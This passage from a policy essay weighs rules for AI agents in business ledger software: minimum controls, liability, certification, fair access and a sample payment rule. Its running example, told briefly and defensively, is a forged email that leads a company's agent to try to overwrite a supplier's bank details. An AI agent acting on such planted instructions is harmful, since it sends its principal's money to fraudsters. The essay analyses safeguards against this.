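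None of the three appears to regulate a workplace platform as such. They might cover Microsoft because it develops models, but not because it runs customers' ledgers. Blocking a model would stop the manufacturer's agent from using it, but an agent running on an approved model could still pay a fraudster. Ansari finds the same gap in earlier rules based on the computing power used to train a model, none of which imposes a duty on how the model is later used.

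### Buyers' conditions and minimum controls

Large buyers could influence how vendors use their power without any new law. A ministry or a carmaker could refuse to buy ledger software unless every agent gets its own account, the buyer receives full logs in an open format, and the vendor's own agents follow the same rules as outside ones. The buyer would enforce these conditions through the contract, and the vendor would pay for the changes and presumably pass the cost on.

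The American government already does this for cloud security through its FedRAMP programme, which normally requires a cloud service to pass a security review before federal agencies use it. But vendors often sell separate government editions, so a control that a ministry demands may never reach the edition the manufacturer uses. User groups such as DSAG could bargain for ordinary customers, though they too would put their own members' losses first.

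A regulator could set mandatory minimum controls, which would reach everyone, by requiring each vendor to ship certain protections switched on and fining those that don't. Most of the technology already exists. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use as built on technology already in commercial production, but warns that this holds only if the company running the AI cooperates and its attackers aren't too capable.

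Euro-area banks already operate under such a rule. Since October 2025 they have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer, and warn the payer if the two don't match. A bank that skips the check has to refund a payment that goes astray as a result. The check could expose the forged bank details if the fraudster's account is in another name. However, businesses may opt out when they send payments in batches, which is how many accounts departments pay suppliers.

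A minimum control can take little staff time. If the manufacturer changes ten suppliers' bank details a week and each phone call takes five minutes, mandatory calls take 50 minutes a week. The main objection is that a fixed list goes out of date as attackers adapt, and vendors may treat it as all they have to do. The list should therefore be short and limited to controls that have worked for a long time. It must also apply to customers that run the software on their own servers, since the vendor can't switch anything on there.

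### Who should pay for a missing control?

Legislators could make whichever party lacks a required control pay for the loss, much as card networks did with shops that had no chip terminals. Courts would enforce the rule, and insurers would probably set premiums to reflect it. The vendor, the customer and the agent's developer would each have a reason to install the controls required of them, so the regulator wouldn't have to inspect them all.

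Contracts are the first obstacle, because business software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays the vendor 50,000 euros a year, it can't recover the full 80,000 euros it lost, even when the vendor is entirely to blame. The law would have to override the cap for the listed controls. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers software released after 9 December 2026, won't do this because it compensates people for injury and for damage to private property or data, not companies for lost payments.

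The main objection to holding vendors liable is that the losses could be enormous, since one faulty gateway update could make a vendor liable to thousands of customers at once. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability, meaning liability without fault, would discourage companies from using agents unless they also had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Tying liability to a few specific controls is more manageable because a vendor can check whether it has shipped them. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That rule suits cases where a model breaks out of its limits better than cases where it acts on a forged email.

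### Certification, and the example of web browsers

Under independent certification, an outside body tests agents against a published standard, and vendors admit those that pass. Developers pay for the test, which may be expensive for a small firm. The main objection is that an assessor that depends on its clients has a reason to pass them, a problem familiar from TRUSTe and card security. The AI Act lets providers of hiring systems assess themselves, so the problem largely doesn't arise there. The European Union has included agentic AI in its new list of technologies for outside assessment bodies, but a hiring agent won't need to be assessed by one.

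Private firms can discipline certifiers, as the makers of web browsers do. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate authority, a company that has checked who controls the site's address. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts and publishes the conditions for staying on it. Authorities must undergo regular audits and report their mistakes, and browser makers discuss many of these reports in public.

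In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority, after a series of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. The change took effect that November, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set a similar deadline. Certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so banks and shops had time to switch. Entrust sold its public certificate business a few months later.

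Browser makers' power to remove a certificate authority is severe, but several things limit its abuse. The criteria and most of the evidence are public, each browser maker decides separately, and websites can get a replacement certificate elsewhere in minutes. Google has a conflict of interest, however, because it also runs a certificate authority. Ledger vendors could copy the published criteria, the months of notice and the protection for existing users. Separate decisions by each vendor would protect developers less, because a developer whom SAP removes can't reach SAP's customers through Workday. The process for removing a certificate authority is also far too slow for dealing with a hijacked agent.

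### Fair access and shared standards

A fair-access law would require a vendor to admit any agent that meets the vendor's published security criteria, on the same terms as the vendor's own agents, and to let developers appeal a refusal. A competition authority or an independent tribunal would enforce it. The vendor would pay to review more agents and lose some of the advantage its own agents now have. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces to give traders reasons for a suspension and a free way to complain, but it covered only traders who sold to consumers, so it excluded developers who sold accounting agents to businesses.

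Vendors would object that outsiders could force them to let something dangerous onto their platforms, and that an authority would have to decide what a fair price is. As with certified delegation, the first objection matters mainly for payments. The second is a practical problem that regulators of telephone and electricity networks have dealt with for decades, usually slowly and at some expense. An appeal body could start with the questions about pretext, particularly whether the vendor's own agents meet the same rule.

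Open standards for identity and logs would make all these options cheaper, because a developer could build one agent ID and one log format for every vendor. The Agentic AI Foundation, which opened in December 2025 under the non-profit Linux Foundation, is the main organization for this work and oversees both MCP and A2A. *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* (Fempel, 2026), a post on SAP's community site, says that SAP joined as a gold member within days of its opening because the rules for agents were still being written and SAP preferred to take part from the beginning.

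SAP's membership is useful because a standard for agents that change ledgers needs the leading ledger vendor's participation. But membership doesn't commit SAP to opening its platform. SAP helps write the standards agents use to connect, and decides separately, in its API policy, which connections it endorses. A vendor can therefore support MCP fully and still refuse every rival agent that uses it.

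Members bear the cost of developing a standard, and vendors don't have to adopt it unless a buyer or a law requires it. The main objection is that large members may shape a standard to suit their own products. Blycha and colleagues propose going beyond technical identity with an independent legal registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. Organisations would admit only registered agents. The registry would help a supplier find out whom to sue, but governments could misuse it as they could a vendor's registry.

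### A short rule for payments

The options work better in combination. An illustrative rule for ledgers might read:

1. Every agent that can change payment details or release payments must have its own account. The vendor must supply the account and the customer must use it.
2. The ledger must hold an agent's change of payment details until a named person records that they have confirmed it, using contact details already on file.
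3. The vendor must admit any outside agent that meets its published security criteria. It must apply the same criteria to its own agents and charge no more than the check costs.
4. A vendor that refuses or suspends an agent must give specific reasons within one working day. An independent reviewer must decide any appeal within 15 working days.
5. A party that fails to supply or use a required control must pay for the loss that results.

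A regulator could fine vendors that break the rule and charge vendors a levy to pay for the reviewers. In the payment example, the forged email leads the manufacturer's agent to try to overwrite the supplier's account number. The ledger puts the change on hold, and a clerk stops the fraud by phoning the supplier on the old number. If something fails, the fifth clause determines who bears the 80,000 euro loss.

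| What goes wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|
| A faulty update from the vendor removes the hold | The vendor |
| The manufacturer runs the agent on a clerk's login, so the hold doesn't apply | The manufacturer |
| The developer lets the agent fill in the confirmation itself | The developer |
| The clerk records a phone call she never made | The manufacturer |
| The fraudster had already changed the phone number on file | The manufacturer, as it would today |

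In the last case everyone followed the rule, so the manufacturer bears the loss. The remedy is to extend the hold to phone numbers.

Now suppose the vendor sells its own payment agent and refuses a competing one from a ten-person developer. It gives two reasons the next day: the developer stores its tokens for 90 days although the published limit is 30, and the agent's underlying model changes too often. The developer appeals. The reviewer upholds the first reason, and the developer shortens its storage period. The reviewer rejects the second because the criteria don't cover model changes and the vendor replaced the model in its own agent twice that year. The reviewer orders the vendor to admit the agent once its token storage passes a new test.

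The developer has lost at least three weeks of sales, which hurts a firm of ten people but is far better than years in court. The vendor has had to let in a competitor it didn't want, and the reviewer may have been wrong about the agent. If so, the second clause limits the damage, because the ledger will hold the newcomer's changes to bank details as it does everyone else's. If the vendor still thinks frequent model changes are dangerous, it can add a limit to its published criteria, but its own agent will have to meet that limit too.
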